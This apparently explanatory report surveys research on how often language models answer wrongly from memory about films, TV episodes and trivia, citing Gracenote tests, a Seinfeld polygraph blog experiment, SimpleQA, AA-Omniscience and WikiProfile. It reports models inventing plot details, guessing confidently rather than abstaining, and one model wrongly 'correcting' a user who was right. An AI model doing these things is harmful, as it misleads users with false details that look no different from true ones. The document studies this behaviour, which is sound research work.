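Critics and students write about representation and symbolism, but few people record which rooms appear on screen. Only 36 questions were about representation and 29 about symbolism, so the results for those two categories are less certain than the others. The pattern still fits the reported cases, where a chatbot could discuss an episode's themes but be wrong about who was in the room.

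These films are older than almost any television series, and the questions were hard even for people who had watched them. Because the models had to choose one of four options and couldn't abstain, the test also can't measure how often they would have invented an answer. It does show that three of the best models of 2026 had large gaps in what they could recall about popular films.

### Television shows and numbered episodes

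Tests on television come mainly from Gracenote, a part of Nielsen that sells programme data to streaming services and so has a commercial interest in the result. For *Ungrounded LLM fabricates every detail* (2026), Gracenote asked a model, which had no source but its training, about 2,600 popular films and television titles in 13 countries. Every detail that Gracenote measured was wrong for 506 titles (19%). For the top 100 films in the United States, the model's answers about the main actors matched Gracenote's data only 53% of the time.

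PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. Gracenote compiled its list of titles in March 2026, so some were newer than the model. A model's training data can't cover a film that didn't exist when training ended. Because the list mixes such films with older ones, the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model gets well-established shows wrong. Similar titles caused other errors. For the 2025 thriller *Heel*, the model gave the right title and year but took the plot and cast from *Heels*, a television drama.

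A second test, Gracenote's *Can AI find the right TV episode?* (2026), covers 100 popular single episodes in each of the 13 countries. For the United States, the model's descriptions were on average 27% accurate when measured against Gracenote's own data, compared with 69% for top shows and films. The model gave no information for 31 of the 100 American episodes. If the average counts those as zero, the descriptions it did give were about 39% accurate.

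Many of the model's wrong episode descriptions were of other episodes of the same show. When asked about season 2, episode 6 of *Stranger Things*, it combined events from several episodes. This result fits reports of models that have learned about a show but mix up its episodes, and it comes from one of the few direct measurements of episode descriptions.

The requests were unusually hard, though, because they gave only the name of the show and the season and episode numbers. Gracenote acknowledges that viewers don't search this way. A model might be able to describe an episode accurately but fail to identify it by its number. A request that includes the episode's title or describes a scene gives the model more information, so the 27% shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of an ordinary episode summary.

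### Newer models and a polygraph in Seinfeld

HAUNT rewards a model for contradicting the user, because the user's favourite scenes are meant to be false. It has no matching test in which the user describes a real scene. In July 2026 the blogger shubhamg reported such a test in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, using a *Seinfeld* episode and several newer models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

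In the *Seinfeld* episode "The Beard", Jerry dates a police officer and won't admit that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*, so she arranges a polygraph test. Jerry asks his friend George, a practised liar, for advice, and George tells him, "It's not a lie if you believe it." When shubhamg asked about the scene and correctly remembered that Jerry had something to hide, Claude Opus 4.8 replied that it was George. It invented a girlfriend for George, a police officer named Gwen, and attributed George's line to Jerry.

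The blogger then repeated the question 30 times with web search off, keeping its typing errors. Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user 19 times (63%), its successor Opus 5 did so twice (7%), and Claude Fable 5 never did. When asked directly who takes the polygraph, Opus 4.8 was wrong only once in 180 attempts, so it had the right answer in memory. As in HAUNT, a model could answer a direct question and still fail when the same fact came up in conversation, though here the model contradicted a user who was right.

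A model's agreement with the user can also be misleading. With the original wording, Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, never wrongly corrected the user. But when shubhamg asked it directly who takes the polygraph, it was wrong in all 36 attempts, naming George 20 times and Elaine 16 times, so its earlier correct answers had probably come from the user. Haiku 4.5, which is smaller still, abstained all 36 times.

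Opus 5 was not better on every measure. It got the direct question wrong in seven of 90 attempts, and six of those errors occurred when it was set to spend little effort on reasoning. Even correct answers about Jerry often included a made-up name for the girlfriend, such as Celia or Gretchen.

These are small samples from a personal blog, and the largest effect comes from one scene. An automatic marker that looked for the first character named produced about ten false findings, so Claude models read the answers instead, and the blogger did spot-checks.

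Wider checks suggest that models make fewer mistakes about most facts in popular fiction than about the polygraph. Models clearly named the wrong character on only one of 15 further questions about television, films and books, and they accepted no false claims about who killed whom. Rereading the answers also revealed false denials. Fable 5 sometimes denied that a real episode of *Frasier* existed, but recalled it perfectly in other attempts at the same question. Models seem most likely to get a fact wrong when, as with the polygraph, relatively little has been written about what happened and another character fits the scene better.

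## How often models answer wrongly from memory

No one seems to have published how often an ordinary summary of a television episode contains something false. The closest figure is Gracenote's 27% accuracy for American episodes, which describes a single model from 2025 that was given only a show's name and two numbers.

Much larger tests exist for short factual questions, where the answer is a name, a date or a number. Researchers can ask thousands of these, mark the answers easily, and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. The model has to answer without looking anything up, as it does when it summarizes a plot from memory. But few of the questions are about television, and test-makers often choose hard ones. Each answer also contains only one claim, while a summary contains a dozen or more.

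### Accuracy, error rate and guess rate

Take a model that faces 100 questions. It gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its error rate is 20%. Its guess rate is 50%, because it failed to give the right answer 40 times and gave a wrong one on 20 of those occasions instead of abstaining. The three rates are tied together:

error rate = guess rate × (1 − accuracy) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

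A quarter of this model's answers were false (20 of 80), even though its guess rate was 50%, because the guess rate is not the share of answers that are false.

The guess rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it can't produce the right one. A model that never abstains has a guess rate of 100% even if it answers 98 questions in 100 correctly. A model could therefore recall nearly everything about *Friends* and still invent something each time its recall failed. Its errors would be rare, but nothing would distinguish them from the correct details around them.

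The phrase "hallucination rate" is also confusing because it has two meanings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the guess rate, while Kalai and colleagues use it for the error rate. One tested model has a rate of 99% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

That model is o4-mini, and the test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, quote one of them, about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Television shows are one of SimpleQA's ten topics, but the results OpenAI published in September 2025 for two of its smaller models combine all ten. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

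| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Guess rate | 99% | 33% |
| Share of its answers that were right | 24% | 46% |

The older o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It attempted 99% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%. If the two models knew about equally much, nearly all of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini did not give would have been wrong.

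Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it did answer. Abstaining prevented many errors, but the model was still poor at selecting which questions to answer.

These are old results for small models, and Kalai and colleagues noted at the time that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA. The comparison is still useful because it separates how much a model can recall from how readily it makes up an answer when it can't, which a user can't do from a single wrong answer.

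### Current models on hard questions

For models of late 2026, the most regular source of figures on wrong answers from memory is a test that Artificial Analysis runs on new releases. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at the test's launch, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

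In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and fixed some that were ambiguous or contained errors. A model gets one attempt at each question and has no tools, so it can't search. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the answers. The 42 topics belong to six domains, none of which obviously covers sitcoms: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

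Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with abstentions counting as zero. Fable 5.2 must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is about 57% of those it didn't get right.

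GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported guess rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Calculating a model's error rate from its guess rate also requires its accuracy, and the net score ranking puts an upper limit on that for most models. Fable 5.2, run at three effort settings, takes the top three places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so no other model can score above 64. For any other model with accuracy A and guess rate g, the net score A − g(1 − A) is therefore at most 0.64, which means A is at most (0.64 + g)/(1 + g). Argon's guess rate is 0.04, so its accuracy is at most about 65%. The other limits below come from the same calculation, assuming that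 the October figures are for version 1.1.

| Model | Guess rate | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | at most 76% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | at most 68% | 4% to 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 65% | 1% to 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score because it can answer so many questions correctly, even though it guesses on more than half of those it can't. Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it fails to fully answer at least a third of the questions. Someone who wants to know what happened in an obscure episode might learn more from Fable 5.2 but be misled less often by Argon.

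A low guess rate doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain that knowing less can make it easier for a model to recognize its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Models usually have this kind of partial knowledge of famous shows.

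The guess rate can also change greatly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% comes from the new set of questions, and the firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions of the question set. The rate also varies with the effort setting. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

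The models show little sign of having learned the answers from the questions that the firm publishes. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The firm removes questions from this test once they become easy, which raises the error rate of any model that was getting them right. Fable 5.2's error rate of 12% therefore doesn't mean that it gets 12% of everyday questions wrong. Suppose the firm put back 3,000 easy questions and Fable 5.2 answered them all correctly. Its error rate would drop from 12% to 6%, but its guess rate would stay at 57%, because that rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Guess rates therefore carry over from hard tests to easy ones better than error rates do, though a model that doesn't know the answer might still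 be more likely to guess about a sitcom than about tax law.

Some models rarely answer wrongly from memory, even when asked about supposedly rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For instance, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. A model working from memory failed if it gave neither of the documented answers or added an incorrect one. The three models that most often recalled both answers, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed on 2% to 3% of the questions. Some of those failures may have been abstentions, so their error rates could be lower.

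Larger models failed much less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model.

The strongest models did so well partly because a model needed only one of the two answers to avoid failing. Pan and colleagues took candidate questions from web pages that AI developers normally filter out of training data, but kept only those for which they could find independent, authoritative support for both answers. Facts that pass this check, such as Mother Teresa's well-known birthday, are likely to appear on better-known pages too.

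Two of these models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong answer about 60% of the time when they answered Bamman and colleagues' questions on old Hollywood hits from memory. The same models failed on 2% or 3% of another set of recall questions.

### Films, music and celebrities in a French quiz

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) directly compared popular culture with other subjects. They took 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, each with four options, from an online quiz collection covering 288 topics in 24 categories. Films have their own category, with 1,080 questions, but television doesn't. Mosolova and Seddah calculated the probability that each of 30 models assigned to each option and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. The models therefore wrote no replies and could not abstain.

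The models did best on subjects such as history and geography. Eighteen of the 30 models scored below 50% on music, films, people and news. Ministral-8B was 27 percentage points worse on music than on history, and the larger Aya-Expanse-32B was 17 points worse.

Allowing for random guesses, which alone would give 25%, a score of 50% means that a model knows only about one answer in three.

One question was about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant at the Hob, a black market. The answer is a mockingjay, a bird that appears on the posters and gives the third book its title. Only four of the 30 models chose correctly. Random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so something about the wrong options or the wording must have misled the models. On another question, all 30 gave the right diameter for a golden sphere in the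 Indian town of Auroville.

Mosolova and Seddah suggest that facts from popular culture are less stable than historical ones, or that standard reference works repeat them less often. They also found that models did worse on questions about recent decades, but recency seems to explain little of the trouble with films, even though many of the film questions are about new releases. When every decade from the 1950s to the 2020s has equal weight, average accuracy on films is 49.7%, and it varies little from one decade to another (a standard deviation of 3.7 points). Recency seems to explain much more of the trouble with news, where accuracy averages 63.8% on the same basis and varies four times as much.

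For comparison, five French speakers answered questions on the six topics where the models scored highest and the six where they scored lowest. On the lowest-scoring topics, which included French cheeses and the tennis player John McEnroe, people did well on the beginner questions and gradually worse as the questions got harder, while the models stayed close to 25% at every level. A person who knows an obscure fact about McEnroe almost certainly knows the basic ones, but the same can't always be assumed of a model. The result is preliminary because there were only five participants, all colleagues of the researchers.

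The study also tested the models on 3,300 questions in six languages. On average, a model answered 52% of them correctly in at least one language and incorrectly in at least one other. Some of this must be luck, since a model that picked at random every time would get mixed results on about 82% of questions. Even so, the results mean that a correct answer in one language is weak evidence that a model can reliably recall a fact.

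All 30 models have downloadable weights and between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and several date from 2024. They are much weaker than Fable 5.2 or Astra, so their scores are weak evidence of how many film questions the best current models would get wrong. The gap between subjects may change less in stronger models, since larger models in the study improved on the hard categories but did not eliminate the gap.

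### From one claim to a whole summary

If a summary makes twelve claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole summary is right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A researcher would therefore report an error rate of 5% when counting individual claims, but about 46% when counting summaries with at least one mistake.

| Chance that each claim is right | 12 claims, all right | 30 claims, all right |
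|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 4% |
| 95% | 54% | 21% |
| 98% | 78% | 55% |
| 99% | 89% | 74% |

A model would have to get more than 99% of its claims right for nine out of ten of its twelve-claim summaries to contain no errors.

The result of this formula depends heavily on which benchmark supplies the error rate, and neither of the following figures is an estimate for television. If summaries failed as often per claim as the best models did on Pan and colleagues' questions, about three-quarters of twelve-claim summaries would be wholly correct. About 13% of the answers that Fable 5.2 gave on AA-Omniscience were wrong, and at that rate fewer than one in five summaries would be wholly correct.

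The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't in real summaries. Suppose 100 summaries of twelve claims each contain 60 false claims in total, again an error rate of 5% per claim. If every false claim fell in a different summary, 40 summaries would be free of errors. If the false claims filled five summaries, 95 would be. The error rate per claim alone therefore doesn't determine how many summaries are free of errors.

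One invented detail tends to lead to others, as Valery's imaginary gun did in ChatGPT's account of "Pine Barrens". This concentrates the errors in fewer summaries, so more summaries are wholly correct. If the 60 false claims in 100 summaries always came four to a summary, 85 summaries would have no errors. The share of wholly correct summaries is also higher when some episodes are harder than others. If a model got 99% of claims right for half of all episodes and 91% for the other half, about 60% of its summaries would be wholly correct, compared with 54% if all episodes were equally hard.

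Differences within an episode have the opposite effect. A model may be reliable on the cast, setting and premise but far less reliable on how the subplot ends. Suppose eleven of the claims are each 99% likely to be right and the twelfth is 51% likely. The average is still 95%, but the chance of a wholly correct summary falls to about 46%. This may be more realistic for a famous show, where a summary can be correct except on the one point that few people wrote about.

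When summarizing a plot, a model can also leave out a scene it barely recalls, or write something vague like "complications follow", and readers are unlikely to notice. A quiz doesn't allow this, so claims in a short summary may be right more often than quiz answers. The model has much less freedom to skip scenes when a user asks for every one in order.

### Counting claims in long answers

Measuring errors in summaries directly means dividing each summary into claims and checking them one at a time. The division is partly arbitrary. "Paulie and Christopher drive to the woods in Pennsylvania to get rid of Valery's body" names the wrong state. It could count as one false claim, or as one false claim alongside four or five true ones about who went, where, how and why. Treating the whole sentence as one claim gives a much higher error rate.

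Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that hallucination is hard to measure partly because an answer can contain several vague claims. They avoid this problem by judging each response as a whole and counting it as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that definition, a summary with one wrong name and a summary of an episode that never existed each count as one error.

Some tests report both the share of attempts that meet every marking criterion and the average share of criteria met. Artificial Analysis does this in a test on long PDF documents, with the first figure as the headline result. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A test of television summaries could report the same two figures. The PDF test doesn't measure how well models answer from memory, because it gives them the documents.

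Company figures need the same care over units. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had become 2% within hours. OpenAI went on changing it, and said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. In the same month, Artificial Analysis gave the model a guess rate of 51%. The 2% and 51% figures don't contradict each other, but they could describe the same questions only if the model got about 96% of them right.

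If OpenAI's percentage is the share of claims that are wrong, and errors are independent, the revision from 4.2% to 2% would raise the share of twelve-claim answers with no errors from about 60% to about 78%. If it is the share of answers that contain an error, the share with no errors would rise from 95.8% to 98%.

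## Tests that separate missing knowledge from failed recall

An error rate shows how often a model is wrong, but not why. Suppose a model writes that Monica and Rachel lost their apartment in a poker game, when they lost it in a trivia contest. The model could make this same error because it never learned about the contest, or because it learned about it but failed to recall it when asked for a summary.

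Researchers can tell missing knowledge from failed recall by testing the same fact in several ways. If a model produces the fact under one condition but not another, it has stored the fact and failed to recall it. The tests below used facts from Wikipedia, trivia questions, film and song credits, and very simple made-up stories, but none used television summaries.

### Ten questions about each fact

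*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) introduced WikiProfile, a test built from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked 13 models ten questions about each fact.

One fact tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions check whether the model has stored this fact. Both give the opening of the article and stop just before Paterson's name. The model continues the passage in the first, and answers a question about who the bassist was in the second.

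Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday English. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers to a question q were right and i were wrong, its grade was g(q) = c / (c + i), and the model passed if the grade was above 0.5. Two definitions follow:

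- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that include the passage.
- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of the open questions that don't.

Abstentions and vague answers don't count towards the grade, so a model fails a question only by giving wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

On the questions that tested encoding, the models answered without "thinking" (the intermediate text that many models write before they reply), because a model might use it to work out an answer it hadn't stored. They answered the other questions both with and without thinking.

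| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall about 26% of them without thinking. For GPT-5, the figure was about 34%. Even with thinking, the models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

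In the Gemma family, the smallest model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest only 23%. Small models mostly get facts wrong because they never stored them. The share of facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. In GPT-5, three-quarters of the remaining failures were in recall.

A fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four, which makes the gap look larger than it would to a user. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both backward questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks only forward questions will therefore see far fewer failures than the headline figure suggests. A passage of about 100 words also gives a model more context than a question does, so some completions may be good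 guesses, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a model could guess.

### Obscure pages and backward questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. The strongest models tested had encoded most of the obscure facts but had more difficulty recalling them. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to a lack of room in the model to store those facts.

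*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which two small models had assigned at least 95% probability, and checked where the first token of the correct answer ranked among all possible tokens. For well-known trivia, that token ranked outside the top 100 in fewer than 8.3% of cases. For obscure facts, it did so in over a third of cases for one of the models, Mistral-7B. A rank in the top 100 doesn't prove that a model knows the answer, since many words begin with the same token, but a much lower rank suggests that it doesn't.

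The direction of a question matters too. Episode guides usually give the title first, then the plot. Asking in which *Friends* episode Monica and Rachel lose their apartment reverses that order, as does the mind-reading question about *Gilligan's Island*. The title, "The One with the Embryos", is no help because it refers to a different plot, in which Phoebe becomes a surrogate mother.

Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and nine models did better on them. A model that can't come up with a title may still pick it out of a list, which suggests that training linked the title and the details in the question in both directions. But the result depends on which wrong options are offered. One wrong option for the question about Paterson's band was Friends Again, which was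 already named in the question as a different band.

A reverse question must also have only one answer. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the test's question about *There's Still Tomorrow* had to include the director's name as well as the festival. Television viewers rarely describe episodes this precisely, and a description like "the one where Ross and Rachel argue" fits many episodes of *Friends*.

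### What thinking recovers

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones.

This is odd, because there is nothing to work out in a question about who played bass. The models trained to think more often got at least one of their eight answers right, and also more often got nearly all of them right. If thinking only made the answers more varied, the first result could come from luck, but the models should have got nearly all eight right less often. That happened with most of the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, so luck may be the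 better explanation for them.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that thinking helps models recall facts they otherwise can't. But when a model invented a fact while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be false. For example, a model that first recalls Ross with his quiz cards will probably go on to recall the trivia contest, but if it invents a card table, it will probably answer that the characters played poker.

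*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models that reason before they answer, and found that they don't recall facts as well as they can with their default reasoning. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helped, though models don't need that instruction for mathematics or coding. Similarly, in shubhamg's *Seinfeld* test, Opus 5 made most of its errors on the direct question at the lowest effort. A summary is harder still, because a model may think once before it starts and then have to recall dozens of details as it writes.

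Recalling every fact separately may not be enough, either. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them, and had the models choose between the two. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose wrongly 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, often when they could correctly answer questions about the relevant facts separately. Sitcom episodes can also be very similar, so a model could know what happens in two of them and still put a scene in the wrong one.

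### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues use a test that needs no source passage. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 other wordings that add no hints, varying the instructions and the settings for how the software picks each token. They call the error a *semantic illusion* if any attempt gives the right answer, and a *confabulation*, in their narrow sense, if every attempt is confidently wrong. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses doubt, they call the error *expressed uncertainty* and don't count it as hallucination.

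They tried this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia and other short factual questions. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were narrow confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", narrow confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The instruction may have helped less than it appears, because an error counts as expressed uncertainty if the model says "I don't know" in even one attempt, and it may have given a false answer in all the others.

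Rewording the question rarely corrected the semantic illusions. For the typical one, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. A viewer who doubts a plot detail and rephrases the question will usually get another wrong answer, and won't know which to believe if the two differ.

Calderon and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared formal with everyday wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But they compared averages over all the facts, which stay the same if everyday wording helps with some facts and hurts with others. They also tried only two wordings per question, and a model that answers a question correctly in just one wording out of six will usually get both wrong.

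A correct answer on one attempt in many can also be luck. If a model picks one of the six friends at random each time, the chance that it names the right one at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance would be lower, but a model that guesses still has good odds when the cast is small. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings didn't make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. The test can also miss knowledge that the model has, because a narrow confabulation may turn out to be a semantic illusion when someone finds a wording that gets the right answer. The share of narrow confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the knowledge that a model lacks or can't reach.

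Few researchers make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. The word meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error in 40%, text unfaithful to a source in 21%, and text that contradicts itself in 4%. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside information, and most of those had not checked whether a different wording, instruction or setting would have been enough.

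They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the errors they had sorted. The seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the narrow confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the narrow confabulations. The seven uncertainty-based methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that openly expressed doubt, which readers least need to be warned about. When the models were free to say "I don't know", these seven methods missed half of the remaining narrow confabulations.

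These results all come from two small models. Larger models have encoded far more facts, so the right wording may correct a larger share of their errors.

### How fame supplies the wrong answer

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied what models tend to write when they can't recall the right detail. They asked six models who had directed each of 10,964 films, who had performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. They measured how famous an answer was by counting its Wikipedia pages in different languages.

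GPT-3.5, an early version of ChatGPT, got 94% of the directors, 72% of the performers and 35% of the birthplaces right. Depending on the subject, 40% to 70% of its wrong answers were more famous than the correct ones. For the other five models, the range was 44% to 79%.

If the wrong answers were, on the whole, as famous as the right ones, about half of them would still be more famous by chance. The film results are close to that for the five models other than GPT-3.5, at 48% to 64%. GPT-3.5's wrong directors were mostly obscure. The typical one had Wikipedia pages in five languages, compared with 21 for the director it should have named. Wrong birthplaces were much more clearly skewed toward famous cities, with the typical wrong city having pages in 186 languages and the typical right one in 75. GPT-3.5 also named the same cities repeatedly. Models seem to favor famous answers most when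 they know least and the possible answers include a few very well-known ones.

In 20% to 40% of GPT-3.5's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. This second pattern may matter more for television. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same kind of mistake about the *Seinfeld* polygraph, naming George instead of Jerry.

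For films and songs, models also tended to give a wrong answer a higher probability when that answer often appeared alongside the subject. So models may be most confident in the mistakes that sound most natural. Ni and colleagues point out that these findings are correlations, and that they couldn't see the models' training text.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested more directly whether a model's errors come from things it has learned about a subject. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived and worked, instead of "Honolulu". They blocked the subject's name from influencing the model's prediction. If the prediction changed a lot, they attributed the error to a learned association.

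For the least popular subjects, Llama 3 8B got 5% of the answers right, 1% were errors that drew on real knowledge, and 94% were other errors. For the most popular, 52% were right, 14% were errors that drew on real knowledge, and 34% were other errors. The model therefore made about half as many errors on the most popular subjects, but the share that drew on real knowledge, which a casual viewer is most likely to believe, was 29%, up from about 1%.

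In a long-running sitcom, each event resembles many others that a model could recall instead. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how common facts crowd out rarer ones that share their context. The hallucination rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the competing fact was, so going from 2 to 20 times as common would add about as many errors as going from 20 to 200 times.

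### Stories that a model learns in pieces

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters how a story is spread over the training text. They wrote 1,800 short stories from templates. In one, Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday. They trained one copy of a model on the whole stories and another on the same stories cut into single sentences, each under a heading such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". Each copy then had to retell a story before answering a question about it, such as how many times Tom went fishing.

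The copies that had learned the stories in pieces and those that had learned them whole both knew their training texts almost perfectly, with errors in at most 0.2% of the sentences. On new questions, the copies trained on pieces got many more sentences wrong than the others. When they did retell a story correctly, they reasoned about it and answered about as well as the others. They had stored the sentences but had trouble bringing the right ones together, which was an early sign of the gap that WikiProfile later measured.

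The models were small even for 2023, with at most about three billion parameters. Larger ones made fewer errors in both conditions. Prato and colleagues estimated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to do as well with the pieces as one with 80 million did with the whole stories. That estimate is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

The result applies only partly to television. A recap normally tells a whole episode on one page, and a popular episode has many recaps that repeat each other, while each of Tom's days appeared in a single text. For the plot of a famous episode, a model is therefore closer to the copy that learned whole stories. The template stories were also unusually easy to confuse, because Tom's Monday was much like any other character's.

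The comparison fits better when an answer has to draw on many episodes. A season-long storyline is spread over 20 or so recaps, often with a sentence or two in each. The dreams in *The Sopranos* are also spread across recaps, and ChatGPT invented one when asked to list them all. Some fans compile such lists, though, and a model that has learned one doesn't need to assemble it.

### A famous show and a famous fact

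A show's fame helps a model most with facts that many pages repeat. Nearly every page about *Friends* mentions that it is about six friends in New York. Far fewer describe the fourth-season trivia contest, although it is one of the best-known events in the series. A minor character's line in the subplot of an ordinary mid-season episode may appear in a transcript, on a fan wiki and hardly anywhere else.

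WikiProfile can't show what happens with the third kind. It ranks facts by how many people view the page rather than by how often the fact is repeated, and it takes them from the opening paragraphs of articles, where editors put what matters most about a subject. The finding that the best models had encoded 95% to 98% of such facts is good evidence that they have also stored the premise of *Friends*, but poor evidence that they have stored a subplot.

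Ni and colleagues come closer to separating missing knowledge from failed recall. They found that accuracy on films and songs depended strongly on how many Wikipedia articles mention the subject and the answer together, and less, if at all, on how famous the answer was. Among facts with similar numbers of such articles, models did better when the fact made up a larger part of the writing about the subject. This suggests that a model would recall a detail mentioned on 20 pages more easily if it came from an obscure film than from *Friends*, where it is one detail among thousands.

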